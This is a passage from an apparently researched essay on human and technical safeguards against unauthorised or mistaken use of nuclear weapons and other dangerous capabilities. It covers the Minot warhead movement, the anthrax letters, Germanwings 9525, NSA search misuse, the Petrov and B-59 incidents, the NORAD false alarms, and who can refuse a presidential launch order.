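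A live missile and a disarmed one look the same from the outside, so to tell them apart someone has to shine a torch through a small window in the missile and read a label. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) identifies four groups that should have verified the payload before the flight. Raaberg's inquiry adds the control room that authorised the move.

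| Who should have checked | What happened |
|---|---|
| Team that opened the shelter | Spent 22 minutes on a job that should take about 45, and missed the warheads |
| Towing crew | Hooked up the trailer without verifying the payload |
| Control room | Gave permission without opening the tracking software, which listed the warheads |
| Aircraft crew chief | Accepted the missiles unchecked |
| Bomber's radar navigator | Looked at one missile, on the pylon that had no warheads |

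Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, dispute one entry, finding that the crew chief had no formal duty to check the missiles because the mission was supposedly non-nuclear. The Defense Science Board held that the same checklist applied whatever the missiles contained. Either way, an exemption for non-nuclear missions would have defeated the purpose of the check, which was to find out whether the missiles were nuclear.

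During the move, the chief of the maintenance bay noticed a problem and told the assistant head of weapons handling by telephone that this pylon had never been through her shop. He rang the leader of the team at the shelter, who replied that the pylon's number was on the office whiteboard. The assistant looked at another schedule and the notes on the board, was satisfied, and did not call the bay chief back. But a supervisor had copied the whiteboard from a meeting that used the faulty slides, so it repeated their error. Raaberg had no doubt that the bay chief would have stopped the move if the assistant had told her what he found.

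This was a common-cause failure, in which one mistaken belief, that the missiles were harmless, weakened all five checks. The team also failed to notice that the live pylon lacked the paper signs marking the safe one as ready for transport.

The live missiles left the shelter on the morning of 29 August and stood by the runway at Minot overnight without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. After landing at Barksdale the next day, the bomber sat unguarded for another nine hours. Nobody noticed that the warheads were missing for more than 36 hours, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). At the hearing, an Air Force general said in prepared remarks that the weapons had always been in the hands of American airmen. The chairman, Carl Levin, asked whether the pilots had known what they were carrying, and the general conceded that they had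 not.

The episode ended when a crew at Barksdale followed its checklist before moving the missiles into storage, looked through the windows and found the warheads. People at Minot had skipped the same simple check. By then a plane had carried the missiles 1,400 miles, and it was partly luck that nothing worse had happened. In an emergency, the flight crew could have jettisoned the missiles without knowing that they contained plutonium.

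Raaberg told the committee that about 25 people had failed in some duty. Blaming them individually doesn't explain why so many failed at once. The Defense Science Board found that procedures had eroded over years as the military paid less attention to nuclear weapons. Crews used to place large signs and orange cones around disarmed missiles, but by then they taped up a sheet of paper. The service had dropped a rule that each group sign for the weapons by serial number. Some Barksdale aircrew thought checking a single missile was normal practice.

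Inspections missed most of this. Minot's bomber wing had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996 and failed one. But in an unannounced test two months before the flight, a pair of weapons handlers failed these same shelter and missile checks. The sergeant in that pair had the same role on the team that opened the shelter on 29 August.

A malicious insider could probably have exploited the same habits. By altering the slides, they might have moved live warheads to the runway past the same people, though stealing them from the base would have been much harder. Problems continued after Minot. Blair cites an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, ranging from equipment faults to deliberate breaches of safety rules.

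### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared charges, so the case never went to trial.

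The laboratory's safeguards were mainly meant to prevent germs from escaping and strangers from entering. An approved researcher could work alone in the containment suite at night. The FBI argued that Ivins had done so for unusually long hours just before the letters were mailed, and that he could not explain why. He was also responsible for a flask of spores that the FBI identified as the parent of those in the letters, because both contained the same set of rare genetic mutations.

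A National Research Council committee reviewed the science in 2011 and found the genetic evidence consistent with an origin in the flask but weaker than the Justice Department had suggested. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture, and the committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. More than 100 other people also had access to material from the flask. The case against Ivins therefore depends a good deal on circumstantial evidence about his behaviour. That case is fairly strong, but the FBI had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was innocent and won a settlement worth $5.8 million.

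If the FBI was right about Ivins, screening failed to exclude him, and he was then able to work alone. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that his mental health history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that officials could have found it in his records. No alarm or stock check revealed a theft. The attack came to light through its victims, and investigators took years to settle on Ivins as their suspect, though he had been helping them analyse the evidence.

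Stock checks are a poor defence against the theft of bacteria because a thief needs only a tiny sample to grow more. A count can reveal that a warhead is missing, but a researcher can take some bacteria without visibly changing what is in the flask, then grow as much as they like elsewhere. Locked freezers don't prevent this when the researcher is authorised to open them.

American rules have tightened since. Everyone who handles the most tightly regulated germs and toxins must pass an FBI background check. Regulations from 2012, still in force in 2025, also require laboratories that hold the most dangerous of these, including anthrax, to assess each person's suitability before granting access and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Staff must have a way to report worries about themselves or colleagues. The rules resemble nuclear screening but do not impose a general two-person rule.

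Scientists have disputed how far controls on insiders should go. In 2009 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended against a national personnel reliability programme like the nuclear one, partly because it saw little evidence that such screening predicts who will turn dangerous. This objection is serious because screening for such a rare danger produces mostly false alarms, as missile warning does. It applies less to requiring a second person in the room, who doesn't have to predict anything but may not recognise a theft that looks like ordinary work.

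### Germanwings Flight 9525

Airliners usually have two pilots, but one is sometimes alone in the cockpit. On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left to use the toilet. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and flew into a French mountainside about ten minutes later. All 150 people on board died.

Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out. Crew members outside could enter an emergency code in case the pilots inside had collapsed, but a conscious pilot could override it with a switch, since a hijacker might force someone to reveal the code. The override also allowed a pilot alone in the cockpit to keep the rest of the crew out. The captain called over the intercom, knocked and tried to break the door down, but could not get in.

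Medical screening had failed first. French investigators found that Lubitz had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, and that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. Neither he nor his doctors told the airline or the aviation authorities. The doctors had duties of confidentiality, and Lubitz risked losing his career. On the outbound flight that morning, he briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet while the captain was away, apparently as a rehearsal, and nobody noticed.

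Three days after the crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would step in when a pilot left. In 2016 the agency let airlines drop the practice if they had assessed the risk and taken other measures. The Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, dropped it in 2017. Critics had argued that the practice kept the cockpit door open longer and put people in the cockpit whom airlines had screened less thoroughly than pilots.

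It is hard to say who was right. An attendant who can't fly might still have opened the door for the captain, which could have been enough to save Flight 9525. But near the ground, a pilot set on crashing can do it in seconds, and even a fully qualified colleague may react too late. A second person protects better when the dangerous act is slow or requires both people to act, as a missile launch does.

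### Analysts who spied on their partners

The US National Security Agency intercepts communications worldwide, and its analysts search what it collects. An analyst could usually run a search without a colleague's approval. The main safeguard was a record of each search, which auditors could examine later. In 2013 the agency's inspector general reported 12 substantiated cases of deliberate misuse since the start of 2003 to Senator Charles Grassley. Several analysts had looked up lovers, former partners or spouses.

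The audits sometimes worked well. In 2005 a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and a review found the searches four days later. An employee who targeted the telephone numbers of nine foreign women between 1998 and 2003 was discovered because a woman he was involved with suspected that he was listening to her calls and told someone. Several other analysts confessed, some during polygraph examinations.

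Twelve cases in a decade is few for such a large agency, but the total includes only the people who were caught. Several cases came to light through confessions or suspicion rather than audits, so the audits probably missed others. Even a perfect audit would have come after the analyst had read the emails. Detecting misuse afterwards may be acceptable for a search, because the agency can punish the analyst and prevent a repeat, but it is not acceptable for a missile launch.

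In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator's privileges, copied and leaked a huge number of NSA files. The agency then announced a two-person rule for system administrators. The rule is meant to stop misuse before it does damage, but it covers only a group small enough to make it practical.

### What a lock adds

Human checks failed in these cases when people trusted a colleague or a schedule, or fell asleep. A coded lock on a weapon doesn't depend on trust, schedules or alertness, so it is likely to hold when people make these mistakes. At Minot, Raaberg found that the bomber's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles and that the codes remained secure. It is unclear how much of this was due to coded locks, because the Air Force blacked out parts of the inquiry before releasing it to Arms Control Wonk under freedom of information law (*Minot AFB Investigation, meet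 FOIA*).

A lock also requires the cooperation of someone far away. A launch officer can befriend, deceive or threaten a partner in the same room, but can't get a code from a partner who doesn't have it. This independence exists only if the code is held elsewhere. Before 1977, the Minuteman panels had locks that didn't provide it, and the cockpit door gave control to the one person it needed to restrain.

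Locks do little about dangers other than unauthorised use. For example, they would not have stopped the Minot crew from dropping plutonium on a field. War on the Rocks adds that American safeguards concentrate on the period before a president authorises any nuclear use. After a first limited strike, the risk of an unauthorised launch grows, just when leaders most need to keep the conflict under control. In laboratories and intelligence agencies, requiring a code from headquarters for each use would stop the work, because staff need to open the freezer or search the database every day.

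The historical record is not proof that the nuclear locks were necessary. In the collection by Ahn and colleagues, Elise Rowan reports no known close call with an unauthorised launch, even in the years when Minuteman crews held their own code and submarines had no coded lock. Perhaps screening and paired officers were enough, or perhaps no officer ever seriously tried. Rowan also warns that official risk assessments may underweight human error and judgement. The case for locks rests mainly on how they work and on how often people at Minot and elsewhere failed to do the checks that would have made a lock unnecessary.

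## Archives on nuclear false alarms and crises: did individuals prevent war?

Even if no officer has ever seriously tried to launch a nuclear weapon without permission, several have had to decide how to respond to an attack that was not happening. Coded locks do little to prevent this kind of honest error. Popular histories credit a few of these officers with saving the world. Whether they did depends on what power each had, who else could have stopped a launch, and what would probably have happened if they had chosen differently.

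### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. A Soviet satellite had reported a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and reports of four more launches followed. Relations with the United States were bad, and the Soviet air force had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) gives the popular version, in which Petrov had about ten minutes to decide whether the attack was real.

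Petrov thought the attack was not real. His superiors had often told him that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also had good reason to distrust the satellites, because he was a software engineer who spent most of his time fixing their program, and the Soviet Union had put them into service before they were ready. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the London think tank Chatham House, adds that the system could not find the missiles' exhaust trails. Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to learn whether he was right.

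Petrov also mentioned that Soviet ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. The radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, so they gave about 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites gave about 30. In a real attack, the radars would also have detected nothing for the first 15 minutes or so.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, concluded that sunlight reflected off clouds probably caused the false alarm. The satellite was almost 32,000 kilometres up, with Malmstrom directly between it and the sun. High clouds over Montana could then have reflected sunlight into its infrared sensors, which detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep sunlight out, but near the equinox that angle let it in. The role of the clouds is a guess, though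 a good one. The year after the false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite that could see the same missile fields from a different direction.

Pavel Podvig, who specialises in Russian nuclear forces, doesn't believe that Petrov prevented a war. Petrov could not launch anything or hold back the alarm, which the computer sent up the chain automatically. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were above him, and only the people at the very top could decide to act. Podvig is sure that someone there would have recognised the alarm as false.

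Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. The popular account assumes that it would have launched as soon as it detected incoming missiles, as American plans allowed. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was working towards launching while an attack was still under way, but even then it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its soil. An alarm could have led at most to a preliminary command, which would have prepared the forces to retaliate. Perimeter, a Soviet system developed in the same decade, is consistent with a country expecting to be hit first. It let a few officers in a bunker send launch orders if they had lost contact with the leadership and nuclear weapons were exploding.

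Podvig is probably right that no launch would have followed directly. His certainty about the higher command centres is less convincing, because they did not judge the alarm independently of Petrov. Petrov's later account suggests that the General Staff was telephoning him for information. If each centre relied mostly on the duty officer's report, a mistaken confirmation from Petrov could have misled all three. A preliminary command would also have been dangerous in itself that autumn, because the Americans might have noticed the preparations and begun their own.

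Petrov's decision therefore mattered mainly because it kept the situation from getting worse. Podvig thinks it took courage to insist that the computer was wrong, and accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Petrov did not claim to have saved the world, and told an interviewer in 2004 that "foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism."

### Vasily Arkhipov and submarine B-59, October 1962

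In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, where the United States had discovered Soviet missiles and imposed a naval blockade. Each submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012), a private research group that publishes declassified documents, describes extreme heat, little fresh water and failing equipment on board. American ships hunting the submarines dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. Washington had explained the signal to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the captains later said that nobody had told them.

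The story comes from Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio intercept team on one of the submarines, B-59. On 27 October, with charges exploding around the hull and no contact with Moscow, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Orlov remembered him saying, "We will die, but we will sink them all." Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be on board and calmed him down. The story spread after a 2002 conference in Havana, where Thomas Blanton, the archive's director, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

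Newer evidence places the crucial moment on the surface. The National Security Archive (2022) published a translation of a talk Arkhipov gave in Moscow in 1997. B-59 had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on and fired more than 300 cannon shells past the boat. Savitsky, blinded and shocked, could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said Savitsky could have instinctively dived at once, and then nobody on board would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at the submarine or around it.

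Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a fuller account to the archive's Svetlana Savranskaya in 2012. He said Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalman and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. If Ketov is right, the blocked stairway and Arkhipov's intervention both helped prevent a launch.

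Ketov was on a different submarine, and Orlov and two other officers from B-59, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, were below deck, so none of them saw what happened on the tower. According to Peace News, a British campaigning paper, the three B-59 officers agree that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied while the submarine was still submerged, then changed his mind and surfaced. He may have given such an order twice, or the witnesses may have merged two moments in the decades before they spoke. Arkhipov resented the story, which he saw as part of a plot to discredit the Soviet armed forces, and mentioned nuclear weapons only when he quoted a headline. His silence about his own role is therefore poor evidence that he had none. The commanders' draft report to Moscow in December 1962 left out the incident.

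Arkhipov had more power over a launch than Petrov did. Lewis and colleagues report that firing B-59's nuclear torpedo required three senior officers to agree, whereas the other submarines needed only the captain and the political officer. Arkhipov could therefore refuse without disobeying anyone. The deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, may also have resisted, because Orlov gave him some credit too. Firing the torpedo did not require a code from Moscow, however. According to the archive, captains had permission to use it if an attack holed their boat. Lewis and colleagues add that they could also use it if they came under fire on the surface. If so, Savitsky could have mistaken the warning shots for an attack that his orders allowed him to answer with the torpedo.

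Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied, but he might not have fired it. On another of the submarines, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov also ordered torpedoes readied, but mainly for show, because he worried that his political officer would report him for reluctance. Savitsky might have calmed down on his own once the boat had dived. But if he had fired, a weapon about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb would have exploded among American warships on the most dangerous day of the crisis. The Americans did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, and nobody had planned how to limit such an exchange.

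Of the cases in this section, B-59 gives the best reason to think that one person's choice mattered, because so few people could have stopped a frightened captain from using the weapon. But Arkhipov prevented a world war only if, without him, Savitsky would have persisted, the third officer would have agreed and President Kennedy would have retaliated against the Soviet Union itself.

### The NORAD alarms, 1979 and 1980

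The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, analyses data from warning satellites and radars and sends the results to other command posts. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three levels of conference for dealing with alarms. Duty officers first compared their data in a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have included the president, but nobody had called one by the time of the report.

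Almost every alarm ended at the first level. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, as well as 3,703 routine ones. Four alarms reached the second level. One of these followed a real launch of four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, during a Soviet exercise in March 1980. According to a White House document released by the National Security Archive, one missile's possible path covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers ended the conference five minutes later, once they knew the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast.

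The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked much worse. NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were using a simulated attack to test NORAD's computers, and the simulation somehow spread to the live warning display. This corrects the usual explanation, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, that a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer. NORAD's commander could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error. Human decisions had certainly made it easier, since NORAD had asked for a separate test computer and failed to get the money. Afterwards the Pentagon approved a separate test facility in less than two months, a process that normally took at least a year.

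In a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter how officers recognized that the attack on the display was false. Within a minute, staff at other command posts noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Within six minutes they had judged the attack false. By then ten fighters had taken off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president. No nuclear-armed aircraft moved. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. That contradicts Brown's account and makes it hard to explain why nobody called a missile attack conference.

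At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and soon 200. The command's staff telephoned NORAD, which saw nothing. NORAD constantly sent out messages to test the lines, in the same format as a real warning. A faulty 46-cent chip was replacing zeros with twos in these messages, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines so that they could escape if the attack was real.

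Officers at each post soon suspected a fault, because the sensors had detected no missiles and different command posts were seeing different numbers of them. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference itself triggered precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that no missiles were coming. Near Washington, a senior watch officer stopped the president's aircraft before take-off, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. On 6 June the chip failed again while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines once more.

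In a well-known but doubtful story about these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at 3 a.m. and heard that 2,200 missiles were coming. He let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour, and he was a minute away from calling the president when another call cancelled the alarm. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, placed this in November 1979. Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980, which seems more likely because the faulty chip behind the alarms that month produced numbers made of twos and zeros, such as 2,200. But notes made at the time by Brzezinski's military assistant cast doubt on whether the call happened as Brzezinski described it.

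No individual had to prevent a war in these cases, and none did. If one duty officer had believed the screen, colleagues at three other command posts could have contradicted that officer using satellites that detect heat and radars that detect solid objects, both of which were independent of the faulty computer. The president would still have had to order a launch. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, and the evidence supports their conclusion.

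Brown was less calm in private than he wanted the government to sound. On 7 June he told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was very serious (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980). Six days later he suggested telling the public that there was "no chance" of an irreversible action based on ambiguous computer data (Brown, *False Missile Alerts*, 1980). That assurance was too strong. Scott Sagan points out that officers might have been more nervous if the same alarm had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The Soviet launch in March came only eleven weeks before the chip failed, and if both had happened on the same night, the sensors would have detected a launch.

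False alarms can also make officers too sceptical. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead somebody to ignore a real attack, as would be expected when real attacks are so rare that almost every alarm is false. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers, who were good at spotting bad data, could have recognised a real attack that began while bad data was coming in, which the 1980 alarms don't show.

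### A rocket in Norway and a drill in Hawaii

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, it looked very much like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had written to Russia a month earlier with the launch site, the likely landing area and a range of dates, but the message apparently never reached the radar crew. As with the submarine captains in 1962, somebody had sent information that would have prevented the scare, but it did not reach the people who needed it.

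Unlike Petrov's alarm, this one reached the president. Within minutes, aides brought Boris Yeltsin one of the three briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch. He spoke by telephone with General Mikhail Kolesnikov, who held another, and they followed the rocket until it was clear that it would land outside Russia. Russian officers had feared that even a single missile might be meant to disable their warning systems with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack.

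Yeltsin had the authority to launch, so he was both the last check and the person most able to make a catastrophic mistake. If he had ordered a launch, only officers who had received a valid order could have stopped it. He waited for better information, which the rocket's path provided within minutes, and Lewis and colleagues do not show that he came close to ordering a launch. They include his drinking among their worries about leaders with nuclear authority, and it was partly luck that the alarm came when he could follow a radar track.

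People can cause a false alarm even when no sensor is involved. On the morning of 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a message to mobile phones across the state warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The message said that this was not a drill, but the agency was running one. A supervisor had played the morning shift a recorded warning that began and ended with the word "exercise" but also contained the words "this is not a drill". The employee later said that he had believed the warning was real, though others in the room had understood that it was an exercise.

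The software prompted the employee to confirm the alert, and he clicked yes. A confirmation prompt is a weaker check than a second person, because someone who believes that missiles are coming will click yes. The agency had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send a second message saying that the alarm was false. It then began requiring two people to send an alert.

The employee had no access to weapons, and the military's sensors showed no missile, so the alert could not have led directly to a launch. But it sent people running for shelter at a time of high tension with North Korea, and a nervous government that saw Americans taking cover might have wondered whether the United States was about to attack.

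### Thirteen near misses, and how many heroes?

Lewis and colleagues collected 13 cases of "near nuclear use" between 1962 and 2002, including Petrov's alarm, B-59, the NORAD alarms and the Norwegian rocket. They conclude that individual decisions, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance", several times "saved the day". They say their list may be complete or may include only a small share of such cases, and they invite other interpretations.

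Individuals used their own judgement in most of these cases, but they disobeyed much less often. Arkhipov used authority that he had, the NORAD officers followed their procedures, and Yeltsin outranked everyone else involved. Petrov was supposed to pass warnings on, and he did, along with his opinion. Investigators later criticised him for not keeping a written record during the incident. In 1973 Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reportedly used her authority to turn down her defence minister's proposal to prepare a nuclear demonstration.

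Gervase Cowell, who headed the British intelligence station in Moscow, committed the clearest breach of protocol. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, was to warn of an imminent Soviet attack by making two telephone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. The calls came in November 1962. Cowell guessed correctly that the Soviets had arrested Penkovsky and broken the code, and he did not tell London about the calls, although he was supposed to.

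This case is unusually informative because somebody else made the opposite choice. Penkovsky's American handler received the same calls and reported them. His superiors made further checks, and as a result the Soviets caught and expelled an American diplomat, but no war followed. The worst of the Cuban crisis had passed by then, so the outcome might have been different in October. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that everyone who stayed calm prevented a disaster.

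In other frightening cases, no individual's wise decision prevented a clash. On the same day as the B-59 incident, an American U-2 spy plane lost its way near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased it, and two American fighters took off to escort it home, carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles that a pilot could fire alone by pressing a few buttons. The U-2 ran out of fuel and glided out of Soviet airspace, and the Soviet and American fighters never met because the area was so large.

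In any crisis that ends without a launch, a historian can always find the last person who could have taken a further step and did not. To show that this person changed the outcome, the historian needs evidence that someone else in the same position would have acted differently, and that evidence is usually missing. Petrov's knowledge of the software gives a fair reason to think that an ordinary duty officer might have done worse. Arkhipov's seniority supports a similar argument, since the other three submarines had no brigade chief of staff on board.

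### What zero failures in thirteen cases can show

Thirteen near misses without a nuclear explosion may sound reassuring. Suppose that each case had the same chance *p* of ending in nuclear use, and that the cases were independent. The chance of getting through all 13 would then be (1 − *p*)¹³. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

The record is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate anywhere from near zero to about 21% per case. It counts against the most dramatic versions of these stories, because if every case had been a coin toss, the world would have had a 1 in 8,192 chance of surviving them all.

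The limit depends heavily on what one counts as a near miss:

| What counts as a case | Cases, all without nuclear use | Highest failure rate compatible at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD threat assessment conferences, January 1979 to June 1980 | 4 | 53% |
| Near misses listed by Lewis and colleagues, 1962 to 2002 | 13 | 21% |
| NORAD conferences on possible threats, January 1979 to June 1980 | 147 | 2% |

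The top and bottom rows describe the same 18 months in the same organisation. A low failure rate per alarm is reassuring only if alarms are rare, and NORAD was holding nearly 100 of these conferences a year. A 2% failure rate, although it looks much safer, would therefore have meant about two nuclear disasters a year.

The 13 cases are not really independent or comparable either. Three of them happened in October 1962, and counting these as one case raises the limit from 21% to about 24%. The list also includes both a pair of silent telephone calls and a standoff in which India and Pakistan kept a million soldiers at high readiness for ten months, and it makes little sense to give these the same *p*.

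Even a precise failure rate would not show how much individuals mattered, because it measures every barrier at once. There would have been no war on 26 September 1983 whether Petrov was the last barrier and held, or was one of four and the other three were reliable. Only evidence about the other barriers can show which is true.

Selection also distorts the record. An all-out nuclear war would have left few people to study it, so historians who count such wars will find none, however great the danger was. This bias is weaker for smaller disasters. Plenty of historians might well have survived the use of a single nuclear torpedo in the Atlantic, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The record is therefore better evidence against frequent small failures than against rare total ones.

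The archives also lack many false alarms that were caught without incident. NORAD kept no record of false messages caused by its own computers before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year. The Soviet Union apparently had its own accident with a training tape in the 1970s, but almost nothing about it is public. Lewis and colleagues found little on China or North Korea, and they note that Britain and the United States look worse than secretive countries partly because they release more information. Finding more of these cases would lower the estimated failure rate per alarm, but it would also mean that officers had faced more alarms than is now known.

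The archives best document how an alarm started and how long it lasted. The NORAD records include memoranda that officials wrote within days, when they could consult the people involved, though they also wanted to reassure the president. Accounts of Petrov's night and the submarine B-59 rely largely on what ageing men remembered years later. Some documents could still reduce the guesswork about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. The Soviet General Staff's records for 26 September 1983 might show whether anyone above Petrov had begun to act on the alarm. Russia has not released them, and its files on the submarine deployment of 1962 also remain classified.

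## Historical cases of unlawful or reckless orders: who refused and who obeyed

### From the president to the missile crew

The president of the United States can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. Since coded locks don't stop a reckless order, any check has to come from the people who advise the president or carry out the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) describes the usual launch sequence. If warning systems detect an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, who describe the apparent attack and the options for responding. A military aide carries a case, known as the football, that reportedly contains prepared war plans. The president picks a plan or, if there is time, asks Strategic Command for an alternative.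 Officers at the Pentagon then confirm the president's identity using codes on a card called the biscuit, and Strategic Command has the crews launch.

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that, so some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. A U.S. missile could then launch from a silo in as little as two minutes, or from a submarine in 15, according to the news site SpaceWar.

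| Who is involved | What they can do about a reckless order |
|---|---|
| Defence secretary, chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other advisers | Argue against it, if the president consults them |
| Pentagon officers who receive it | Confirm that it comes from the president |
| Commander of Strategic Command | Advise, question its legality, or refuse and risk dismissal |
| Missile, submarine and bomber crews | Confirm that the message is authentic, or refuse to act on it |

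Refusal by a single missile crew would probably not stop a launch. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, explained that five launch centres share control of each group of 50 missiles and that any two of them can launch the whole group. Four of the five crews would therefore have to refuse to prevent a launch. Even if each crew independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the missiles would still launch about 80% of the time. The system has spare crews in case an attack destroys some of the centres.

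### Hering, Schlesinger, Milley and the generals

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and was training as a Minuteman officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. It held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer, and Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being. The Air Force later discharged him.

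The Air Force's position had some merit. A crew underground cannot assess the president's state of mind, and an enemy might doubt that crews would ever fire if they waited for evidence of it. But the officers above Hering had no procedure for assessing the president's state of mind either.

As President Nixon's resignation approached in August 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. The story depends heavily on Schlesinger's own account, and no written instruction is publicly known. If he gave the instruction, he was adding a veto that the rules for nuclear launch did not give him.

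Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did something similar two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. In *Peril* (2021), the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report that he called in the senior officers of the Pentagon's command centre and had each confirm that Milley must be involved in any launch. Milley made this sound routine in his memorandum to Congress. He wrote that he was part of the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command, and that he would join a conference to authenticate the order and make sure that the president was "fully informed". Both versions may be accurate. Reminding officers to include an adviser is within the rules, but if Milley had meant to block an order, he would have exceeded his authority.

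In November 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, told a Senate committee that he would have refused to proceed with an order he thought illegal. A senator asked what would happen then, and Kehler said he didn't know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official at the same hearing, suggested that the president could find a new commander or a new defence secretary. A few days later General John Hyten, who then held Kehler's old job, told a conference in Halifax that if an order were illegal he would tell the president so, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options.

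Hyten's account is believable for a strike that a president has discussed for days. But it assumes that the president wants to know what is legal and that there is time to draw up another option. Military lawyers review prepared plans in advance, which gives a commander less reason to object when the president picks one. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

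### Why one person decides

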